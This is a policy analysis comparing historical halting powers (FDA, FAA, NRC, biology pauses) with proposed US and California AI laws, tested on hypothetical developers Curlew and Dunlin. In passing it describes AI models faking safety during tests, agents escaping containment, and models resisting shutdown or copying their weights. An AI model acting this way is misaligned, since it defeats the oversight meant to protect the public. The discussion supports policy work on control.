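Unless patients are in immediate and serious danger, the FDA tries to resolve problems with the company before putting a clinical trial on hold. The company can ask the FDA to reconsider a hold, but it cannot continue the trial in the meantime. In 1997, Congress set a legal deadline for the FDA to respond (FDA, 1998). Without a deadline, officials could turn a temporary hold into a ban by not replying.

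Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018) reports that the FDA issues hundreds of hold letters a year. Holds are therefore fairly routine, unlike the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June. Some are partial holds, which stop only part of the testing. The FDA can also end testing permanently, but this is slower because it must normally propose the termination and let the company respond first, according to eCFR.

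Of the FDA's grounds for a halt, missing information would change AI training the most. Anthropic gave inconclusive tests as one reason for dropping its promise to pause. Under the FDA's approach, that uncertainty could have been a reason to wait. However, gathering better evidence might take longer than building the next model, so a strict version of this rule could delay every frontier run for months. Anyone who wants a much slower pace would welcome that, but a legislature should understand how much the rule would stop before adopting it.

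Drug trials are easier to monitor than AI training runs because harm appears one patient at a time and doctors can compare patients who took the drug with those who did not. A training run has no comparison group, and the first serious accident could affect many people at once. Those people may not have volunteered for the risk, as trial patients do. An AI model could also learn to look safe during tests, which a drug cannot do.

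### A manufacturer that helped certify its own aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei took as a model in June, approves new aircraft designs but lets selected employees of the manufacturers do much of the checking on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft well, and the FAA would need many more engineers to do the work without them, but the manufacturers pay their salaries.

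This system failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which relied on only one sensor at a time and pushed the plane's nose down when that sensor indicated the nose was too high. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not know about or fully understand the change. On October 29, 2018, a faulty reading set off the software repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing 189 people.

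The FAA reminded pilots how to respond to the problem but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. In December an FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators then grounded the aircraft at different speeds:

| Regulator | Grounded | Cleared to fly again |
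|---|---|---|
| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2, 2021, though Chinese airlines resumed flights only in January 2023 |
| European Union | March 12, 2019 | January 27, 2021 |
| Canada | March 13, 2019 | January 20, 2021 |
| United States | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 |

The regulators disagreed mainly about how much evidence they needed. China acted because two new aircraft of the same model had crashed in similar circumstances. On March 12 the FAA announced that it had found no basis for grounding the MAX. It grounded the plane the next day, citing satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site.

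The FAA may also have hesitated because it had certified the aircraft. Grounding a plane means admitting that an earlier approval might have been wrong, and a regulator that had licensed a training run might be reluctant to halt it for the same reason. Foreign regulators were a useful check because they could act without waiting for the FAA.

Grounding an aircraft is more like blocking a model's release than halting its training. The grounding kept passengers off the 737 MAX, but Boeing kept building the planes until January 2020, when it had about 400 undelivered aircraft in storage and chose to suspend production.

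Aviation regulators also had evidence that an AI regulator would lack. Each plane carried flight recorders, and because hundreds of nearly identical planes were in service, two similar crashes pointed to a shared flaw. Every frontier training run is different. Boeing's only big rival, Airbus, did not use MCAS in its planes, but an AI developer's rivals may be training models with the same dangerous tendencies.

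### Two pauses in biology

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, creating recombinant DNA. Some feared they might accidentally make a common bacterium resistant to antibiotics or able to cause cancer. In July 1974, 11 scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. The group could not enforce its request, but biologists appear to have complied.

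In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the experiments with precautions matched to the estimated risk, and to keep putting off the most dangerous ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued its own guidelines in 1976. The feared accidents did not happen, and the NIH soon began relaxing the guidelines.

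The moratorium lasted only seven months and covered a few clearly described experiments, and scientists could end it at a conference. Most of the laboratories depended on public grants. There was also little money to be made yet, since Genentech, the company that started the biotechnology industry, did not open until 1976. Homeland Security Newswire makes the same contrast with AI, arguing that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

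The scientists who paused were still judging the safety of their own work, and some people who lived near it wanted a say. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT. It let the experiments go ahead only after a panel of residents had studied the question.

The government led the second pause, which covered "gain-of-function" research, experiments that could make a virus more harmful or contagious. On October 17, 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such work on influenza, SARS and MERS. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause affected 21 NIH projects, but its definition was too broad, and the agency later exempted 10 of them, including work researchers considered important for fighting outbreaks.

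The pause lasted more than three years, ending on December 19, 2017, when the health department adopted a process for reviewing risky proposals before funding them. The White House had not set an end date, and the review process did not exist when the pause began.

Both pauses stopped the research itself, so they are closer to a halt in training than a grounding is. But the government's power came from its grants, and private or foreign laboratories could continue with their own money. Frontier developers pay for training with investors' money and their own revenue, so the closest equivalent to cutting off a grant would be cutting off their chips or cloud computing.

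### Warnings, reserve powers and restarts

An operator can act fastest, so giving it a legal duty to stop is useful even when a regulator also has the power to stop the work. But operators may be asleep, as at Peach Bottom, or may have too much at stake to judge the danger fairly. An independent recommendation to stop, such as one from a trial committee, makes bad news harder to ignore. An AI evaluator without the power to stop a run could have a similar effect if the developer had to act on its warnings or explain to a regulator why it would not.

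The people closest to the work also need protection if they speak up. Federal rules protect nuclear workers who report safety problems. According to NRC records, the agency imposed a penalty in February 1987 over the dismissal of a Peach Bottom employee who had engaged in protected activities. The NRC learned of the sleeping operators the next month. The sleeping had already gone on for months, so the rules had not been enough to expose it earlier.

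Boeing had a similar weakness. Among employees who checked aircraft on the FAA's behalf and answered a 2016 company survey, 39% perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. California's SB 53 protects some employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but people who fear for their careers may also need a way to report confidentially to someone outside the company.

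A regulator's power to stop work is useful only if the regulator has enough skilled people to notice when to use it. The NRC is now shifting staff away from oversight. Nuclear Engineering International reports that changes adopted on March 30, 2026, should reduce the hours inspectors spend on routine checks. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains that inspectors will also document fewer problems of very low safety significance. This could free them to concentrate on serious dangers, but the inspectors who saw the acid deposits at Davis-Besse did not think the deposits looked serious.

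The NRC is losing expertise as well. Commissioner Bradley Crowell warned that the people who have left are "the very senior, most experienced folks" (FedScoop, *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*). A rule published in November would also limit the NRC's outside safety advisers mainly to reviews that the law requires (The Vanguard USA, *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*, 2026), though the NRC's chair says this will let them focus on what matters most. If a long-established regulator can lose experienced staff this quickly, a new AI agency could too, especially when developers can pay its experts far more.

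Nuclear regulation is strictest about restarting after a serious failure. GAO (1997) described three plants, Millstone, Salem and Cooper, whose owners had shut them down themselves but needed the NRC's approval to restart them. At Peach Bottom, the owner first had to submit a detailed plan for meeting the NRC's requirements. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that the commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let the plant reopen, two years after the shutdown. Davis-Besse also stayed closed for two years, and the NRC required continuing independent assessments and assigned an extra inspector when it let the plant restart.

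Two years would be a very long halt for an AI developer. The FDA's shorter procedure may suit training runs better. Officials list the problems, the company responds to each one, and the officials must answer within 30 days. In July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after a serious security incident. If it had been required to show someone outside the company that every route to the internet was closed before restarting, it would probably have restarted later, and the Hugging Face break-in might not have happened.

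## How would the laws now proposed divide the responsibility?

Most of the laws that American politicians and AI companies have proposed would help outsiders notice a dangerous training run. Only a few would let anyone outside the company halt one, and none is in force yet.

Suppose a large developer, Curlew, is halfway through a training run when tests of a checkpoint show that the model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. Curlew has not finished the safeguards that such a model needs. It plans to use the model only for its own research, not to release it, and wants to keep training. The run has already passed 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in American laws and bills.

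### Two earlier designs

In July 2023, researchers led by Markus Anderljung published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed safety standards for frontier models, a duty to register and report on them, and ways to make developers comply. One option was to require companies to get a license to release a frontier model, or even to train one. The researchers, who included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, thought licensing suited only the riskiest activities and would have been too burdensome to apply to the models of the time.

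If training required a license, the regulator could stop Curlew by withdrawing the license when the test results came in. A license required only for release wouldn't give the regulator that power, because Curlew isn't releasing anything. The bills now before Congress differ in whether they would license training or release.

OpenAI openly supported licensing in 2023, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from CSIS, a Washington research institute. The federal government later began to oppose states that tried to regulate frontier AI.

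In 2024, California's legislature tried a different design, Senate Bill 1047, which would have let developers train models without permission as long as they were able to stop. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. Before training, a developer would have needed a way to shut everything down promptly, including the training itself, and a written safety plan describing when it would do so. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. If a violation caused serious harm or an imminent threat to the public, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the model's computing, or 30% for later violations. On a run with $200 million of computing, the penalty for a first violation would have been at most $20 million.

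SB 1047 would have required Curlew to have a working off switch and a rule for using it, but Curlew would have written the rule. The bill would also have barred developers from using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, except to train or test it. Curlew could not have used such a model for its research, but it could have kept training it unless its own plan required a halt.

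Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he rejected a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" (quoted in California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). He also complained that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then convened experts who helped shape California's current disclosure law.

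### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes an explicit power to halt training. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a model after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

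A risk is catastrophic under the bill if a model could materially contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of the following:

- The model helps someone make or release a biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon, in a way that public sources would not.
- The model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or extortion, without meaningful human oversight.
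- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

"Imminent" means that the risk is present or impending.

The largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private evaluator licensed by the government. The evaluator could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

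Curlew's evaluator could therefore alert officials while training was still under way. The Secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on preliminary evidence. Curlew would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once Curlew met them.

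Curlew could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court in Washington. If it ignored the order, it could face penalties of $10 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting 90 days could cost $900 million, which a company might pay if it expected the model to be worth more. Willful violations would also be crimes, which might deter executives who would be willing to pay the fines.

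The July bill would let the government halt Curlew's run but not require it to. Curlew's lawyers could argue that a model on the company's own computers poses no impending danger. Officials could reply that thieves might steal the model or that its agents might escape, as OpenAI's did in July. The outcome would depend on how strictly a judge read "impending".

Curlew would have to follow its own published safety framework, but the bill doesn't specify a test result at which a developer must stop. The evaluator would judge whether, with Curlew's precautions in place, the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Honest evaluators could disagree, especially about a model that might both find cures and help hackers.

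The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might have prevented the June order against Anthropic. But officials could try to avoid the limit by calling the danger a national security problem and using export controls again.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls the bill "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the bill creates the office that would run the system in a single line of its definitions. The official in charge would have to write rules for company frameworks and license the evaluators, and the bill gives only 180 days for the main rules. An office that started with almost no staff would struggle to do this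 well, and officials who relied on barely vetted evaluators might miss a dangerous run or halt a safe one.

Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* defends the use of private evaluators, which would compete on the quality of their work and could lose their licenses if it was biased or shoddy. The idea goes back to April 2023, when the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in which the government sets the goals and private regulators compete to meet them.

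Evaluators could also compete by being lenient, because developers would choose and pay them. The threat of losing a license would discourage this only if the government checked evaluators' work often enough to catch a bad one. The bill responds to part of the problem by requiring Congress's audit office to report every year on whether evaluators are independent of the industry.

### Did the power over training survive?

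Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not signed on to the changes. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The July version would have barred states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, which would have blocked much of what California now plans.

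Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill would still let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Neither account makes clear whether Trahan kept the power to suspend development. If the final text let the Secretary block only a release, the government could no longer use the bill to stop Curlew, though supporters could still truthfully say that it lets the government block dangerous models.

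### The MONITOR Act and other reviews before release

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system. Independent organizations would test advanced models, and developers could not release them until a new regulator in the Commerce Department approved them. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the administration approved in July before its broad launch.

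Curlew could finish its run without applying for approval, because it doesn't plan a release. Requiring a license for release may still discourage some dangerous runs, since a company that expects the regulator to refuse a product has less reason to build it. But this doesn't work for research models, which drove the Hugging Face break-in.

Several other proposals have the same limit. The American AI Security Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would make developers give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before releasing them. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to follow the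 agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline.

A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead have the Energy Department approve AI systems before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has experience handling dangerous technology and secrets.

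Representative Pramila Jayapal would license the company as well as its products. Her National AI Charter Act, which is still only a framework, would require a company worth at least $1 billion to get Congress to approve its right to operate, and to renew that approval every ten years. *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would also need approval before release. The threat of losing its charter might make Curlew more careful in general, but a review every ten years would not help with a decision that has to be made this week.

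### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, would give the government a larger role inside AI companies. Government evaluators would work in the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release, according to Hashim and colleagues. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

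This would let the evaluators see the test results during the run, and Curlew would have to pass a government test before using the finished model for research. Knowing that, Curlew might choose to halt the run and build the safeguards. But a rule about internal use doesn't itself stop the training that comes before that use.

The draft also includes emergency orders, which Rep. Sara Jacobs says are for stopping models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Stopping a model could mean halting its training or only taking it offline, so the final bill should mention training explicitly. Jacobs also promises civil penalties, and the sponsors promise due process for the companies.

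SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with pacing. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or to limit the "inputs" to developing them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let the Center ban fully automated AI research.

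A limit on inputs such as computation could give a training run a stopping point that everyone knows in advance. Suppose Curlew's last model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the agency let each new model use at most three times as much computation as the one before. Curlew would have to stop at 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nobody would have to interpret a test, but the rule would stop the training of a harmless model at the same point as a dangerous one.

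The bill's main weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, though the emergency power would start almost immediately. If Congress passed it in the spring of 2027, the evaluators and standards would be in place in the autumn of 2028. Jack Clark thinks AI might achieve full recursive self-improvement in 2027.

A smaller bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would require the testing center to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes the bill as a direct response to the petition that AI company employees signed in July. The results could help officials decide when to use a power to halt training, but the bill would not grant that power.

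### A kill switch and a permanent ban

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Companies would have to maintain a way to stop their most powerful systems and report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence agencies. A company that defied an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations.

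The AI kill switch bill would not cover Curlew's run. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and the operator must have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. A model still in training has earned nothing. The bill also excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it, which began in such a test and involved an unreleased model.

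Lieu and Moran could fix this by covering internal models and any test in which a model gets out of its test environment. The duty to maintain a working switch would also be worth extending to training, since OpenAI's automatic stop failed during a run in September.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further and permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes their definition, which covers systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems able to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

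Congress would thus decide once for every company, with no later decision about when to resume. A ban makes sense if no safeguards could be good enough, as Casar seems to believe. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that he wrote after Amodei's November essay, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control."

It is unclear whether the ban would apply to Curlew. A model that is very good at hacking might be worse than people at many other things, so it might not meet the first part of the definition. Prosecutors could argue that it meets the second part, because it might help undermine a government. Models already outperform people at many tasks, so the law would need to specify how many tasks count. Training also creates new abilities, so a company might learn that it had broken the law only after building the model. A ban would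 work better with a lower threshold that made companies stop before they reached the forbidden level.

### What California might do

In late 2026, California's Government Operations Agency published recommendations it had developed with the state's emergency services office and four outside AI experts. Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047, supports them. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, also supports them and calls them much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose.

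The plan divides the tasks differently from the federal bills:

- Every large frontier developer would have to meet minimum safety and security standards and let state-licensed evaluators see the people and information they need. The state would receive their findings unredacted.
- Each developer would need a tested plan for shutting down its models. An evaluator would check it, including against a model that resisted or copied its weights elsewhere.
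- Developers would have to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The deadline for most incident reports would fall from 15 days to two.
- The state could order an immediate shutdown if danger was imminent and the company was not already acting.

The last condition gives the company the first chance to stop the training run, and the state acts only if the company does not. Nuclear regulation works in much the same way.

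The plan also puts the burden of proof on the company. If Curlew could not show that it was complying with the standards, a court could forbid any further model development until it did. This is a clearer way to halt Curlew's run than the emergency power, because a shutdown order might apply only to models already in use. It would also suit cases where the evidence is unclear, because the court would need to decide only whether Curlew had shown that it met the standards, not whether the model was about to cause a disaster.

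However, a court may need weeks to decide, and a halt under this rule would depend on what the standards required. If they did not cover safeguards for hacking ability during training, Curlew might be able to show that it was complying and continue training.

### A cap on AI doing AI research

The most unusual recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement. Companies would report every quarter how they divided their computing power, including how much went to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

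Suppose Curlew has a million chips and uses 400,000 of them for AI agents that do AI research. A 10% cap would cut that to 100,000. But if Curlew later had two million chips, it could legally use 200,000. More efficient models would also get more research out of each chip. A limit on the absolute amount of computing would be stricter, though it would need regular revision as well.

Companies could also get around the law by describing AI research as ordinary engineering. An agent that cleans training data or repairs a testing program may be doing either, or some of both. Wiblin warns that the law has to define AI research in a way that prevents such relabeling. Inspectors can count chips fairly easily, but they would need access to the company's records to learn what the chips are doing.

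The cap would slow the research that makes the next run more dangerous, and it could apply before any model had failed a test. It would stop Curlew's current run only if AI agents were doing the research for it and Curlew had exceeded its share.

The plan faces other obstacles:

- Companies might challenge the law in court on the grounds that it restricts speech, regulates business outside California, or allows shutdowns without due process.
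- There are not yet enough qualified evaluators to audit every developer in depth.
- The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, endorsed standards, independent checks, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but did not mention the cap.
- A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028.

Legislators could make the law take effect at once with a two-thirds vote. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, but they would need to agree among themselves, perhaps on a weaker bill. In a special session, the law would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended. If the session finished in March, the state could have its new powers in June.

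### Anthropic's two answers

In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. It concerned disasters in which AI killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or did more than $1 billion in damage. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the draft would make it hard to block a model.

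To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead.

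Under the Anthropic draft, officials who wanted to stop Curlew would first have to persuade a judge, and it is uncertain whether the judge's order could apply to training at all. Under the July FRONTIER Act, officials could issue the order themselves and defend it afterward. This difference matters because a run may last only weeks. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but they are less likely to do so if they have to settle technical questions themselves.

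After the June export order and the Pentagon's blacklisting, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, concluded that the company worried more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about its ability to enforce them against everyone. A judge could protect a company just as well by reviewing an emergency order within a few days after it takes effect.

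Other parts of the draft are harder to defend. Evaluators could certify themselves, without a license or official standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicts they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks, which would rule out California's plan. After criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the language on state law was not precise enough and the company would revise it. Hashim praises the draft's provisions on security, escaped models and automated research.

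Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published five principles for legislation that would give the government much more power. According to Common Dreams, a developer would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and meet safety thresholds before advancing its models further. Officials could block unsafe models and, under Amodei's outline, training runs as well.

Amodei's principles come closest to requiring Curlew to stop. If the agency had set a threshold for hacking ability and Curlew lacked the safeguards for it, Curlew could not continue, and officials would not have to prove that an attack was imminent. But he lets the agency choose the threshold. A threshold that no model would cross for years would have no effect on Curlew, and a very low one could stop most of the industry.

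The outline also includes the legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. The wait would not interrupt Curlew's run, because it would begin after the run finished. If all progress stopped during each wait, as Olle Häggström assumed for Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version, the legal wait would add 360 to 540 days over six generations of models. The real delay would be shorter, because companies would keep doing other research during the waits.

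Common Dreams reports that some AI safety experts say Amodei's plan would still fail to stop the most dangerous advances. Companies could keep building more powerful models as long as they passed the tests and waited. This criticism assumes that the tests will miss something important, which is plausible because models are becoming harder to monitor.

### What OpenAI wants

OpenAI published its own proposal for federal law, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. The blueprint argues that the government has abilities no company can match, including classified intelligence, secure computers, and expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear defense. This is a good argument for letting officials run some of the tests.

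The blueprint would give those officials little power to act on the results. Khan's (2026) close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, finds that the evaluator could not block a model's deployment and that the developer could release the model once a deadline had passed. The blueprint would not constrain Curlew, since Curlew is not planning a release and the evaluator could not prevent one anyway.

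A deadline has the reasonable purpose of preventing officials from blocking a product by never finishing their review. The Food and Drug Administration has a similar deadline when a drug trial is on hold, but the trial does not automatically resume if the agency misses it. Under OpenAI's blueprint and Gottheimer's bill, a slow or understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through by doing nothing.

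Hashim and colleagues report that in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Such standards could help define when a run should stop, but someone would still have to apply them to Curlew and have the authority to halt its run if it failed to meet them.

### Which proposals could stop Curlew?

The table assumes that Curlew wants to continue. "Possibly" means that the answer depends on wording that the sponsors have not settled or that a court might dispute.

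| Proposal | Who detects the danger | Who decides | What triggers action | Could it halt Curlew's run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing paper (2023) | Developer and regulator | Regulator | Failure to meet license conditions | Yes, if a license covers training |
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Developer and auditors | Developer; a court if the state sues | The developer's own plan, or a violation | Only if its own plan required a halt, or a court ordered one |
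| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developer and licensed evaluator | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, at the Secretary's discretion |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Developer and licensed evaluator | Commerce Department | A dangerous model | Possibly |
| MONITOR Act | Independent evaluator | Commerce regulator | Application to release | No, not through its release license |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators in the company | Commerce Secretary; testing center for pacing | Serious and immediate danger, or a breach of pacing limits | Possibly |
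| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer | Homeland Security | Incident outside testing, involving a commercial system | No |
| Sanders–Casar ban | Developer and prosecutors, presumably | Congress, in advance | Superintelligence | Possibly, and permanently |
| California recommendations | Developer and state-licensed evaluator | State in an emergency; otherwise a court | Imminent danger, or failure to prove compliance | Yes, through a court; possibly by emergency order |
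| Anthropic's leaked draft | Self-certified evaluator | Federal court | Catastrophic risk | Possibly, but slowly |
| Amodei's five principles | Embedded evaluators and mandatory tests | Regulator | Unacceptable risk, or an unmet threshold | Yes, and a threshold could require it |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Government evaluator | Developer | None that blocks a release | No |

The test case is difficult for most of the proposals because nothing has gone wrong yet. Release reviews start too late for Curlew, and emergency powers may require a more immediate danger than a bad test result. Proposals that set a standard for continuing to train handle the case best. Amodei's thresholds and California's burden of proof both set one, although neither has become a bill.

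### Could any of this pass?

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats against 173 Republicans in the new House, and 56 against 44 in the Senate. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress begins in January will expire, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Lieu hopes to pass the Kill Switch Act before then.

A majority may not be enough, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Democrats would need at least four Republicans to reach that number. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each house to override him. Democrats would then need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if every member voted. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports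 that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and has bristled at anything that might slow it down.

Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and respond quickly to accidents.

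Congress might be more likely to pass a short bill than a complete system of licenses and evaluators. The bill could create an emergency power over training, with the time limits and hearings from the July FRONTIER Act, and leave the rest for later. Officials would still depend largely on developers to tell them about a dangerous run, so the bill would also need a reporting duty that covered unreleased models.

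## Who pays if a run should have been stopped and was not?

Until Congress passes one of these bills, American developers will mostly decide for themselves whether to stop a run. Courts can still make them pay damages after a bad decision. This liability can make a company more careful even if no official understands the run. But it works only if victims can prove their case and the company can afford the damages, and both are doubtful for the largest disasters.

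### What a victim would have to prove

Negligence is the usual rule for accidents in American law. It makes a company pay for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm it caused however careful it was. Courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives.

Suppose a developer, Dunlin, keeps training a model after a test shows that the model attacks computers unrelated to its task. Agents running the model later escape and destroy a port's cargo systems, and the port sues.

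| | What the port must prove in negligence | Dunlin's likely answer | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Dunlin owed care to outsiders its training might harm | It had no dealings with the port | The port must show that the rule covers training |
| Breach | A reasonable developer would have stopped | The test was inconclusive, and rivals were continuing | No proof needed |
| Causation | Stopping would probably have prevented the attack | The agents would have escaped anyway | The port must show only that Dunlin's model did the damage |
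| Damage | The port suffered a loss that the law recognizes | The loss was smaller or purely financial | Same proof needed |

To show that Dunlin breached its duty of care, the port could use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Under this formula, a company is careless if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the harm. The harm includes everyone's losses, not just the company's. It would not be enough for Dunlin to show that its rivals took the same risk. In 1932 Hand held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them.

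The port would struggle to get the evidence, because Dunlin holds the test results and logs. In a summary of its model state law, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see". Its bill would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

Causation may be even harder to prove. Suppose continuing the run created a 10% chance of the attack, and a halt would have reduced it to 6%. The failure to halt would then account for only four in ten such attacks. Civil courts usually require proof that the failure more likely than not caused the harm, so the port would get nothing, even if the halt would have been well worth its cost. If a halt would have reduced the chance to 4%, the port could recover all its losses.

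Dunlin could not simply blame its agents, at least in California. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) describes a state law that stops developers from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense.

Lawsuits over defective products may not help much with an unreleased model. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would let people sue over defective AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. But product law mainly covers things companies sell or supply, and Dunlin had not supplied its model to anyone.

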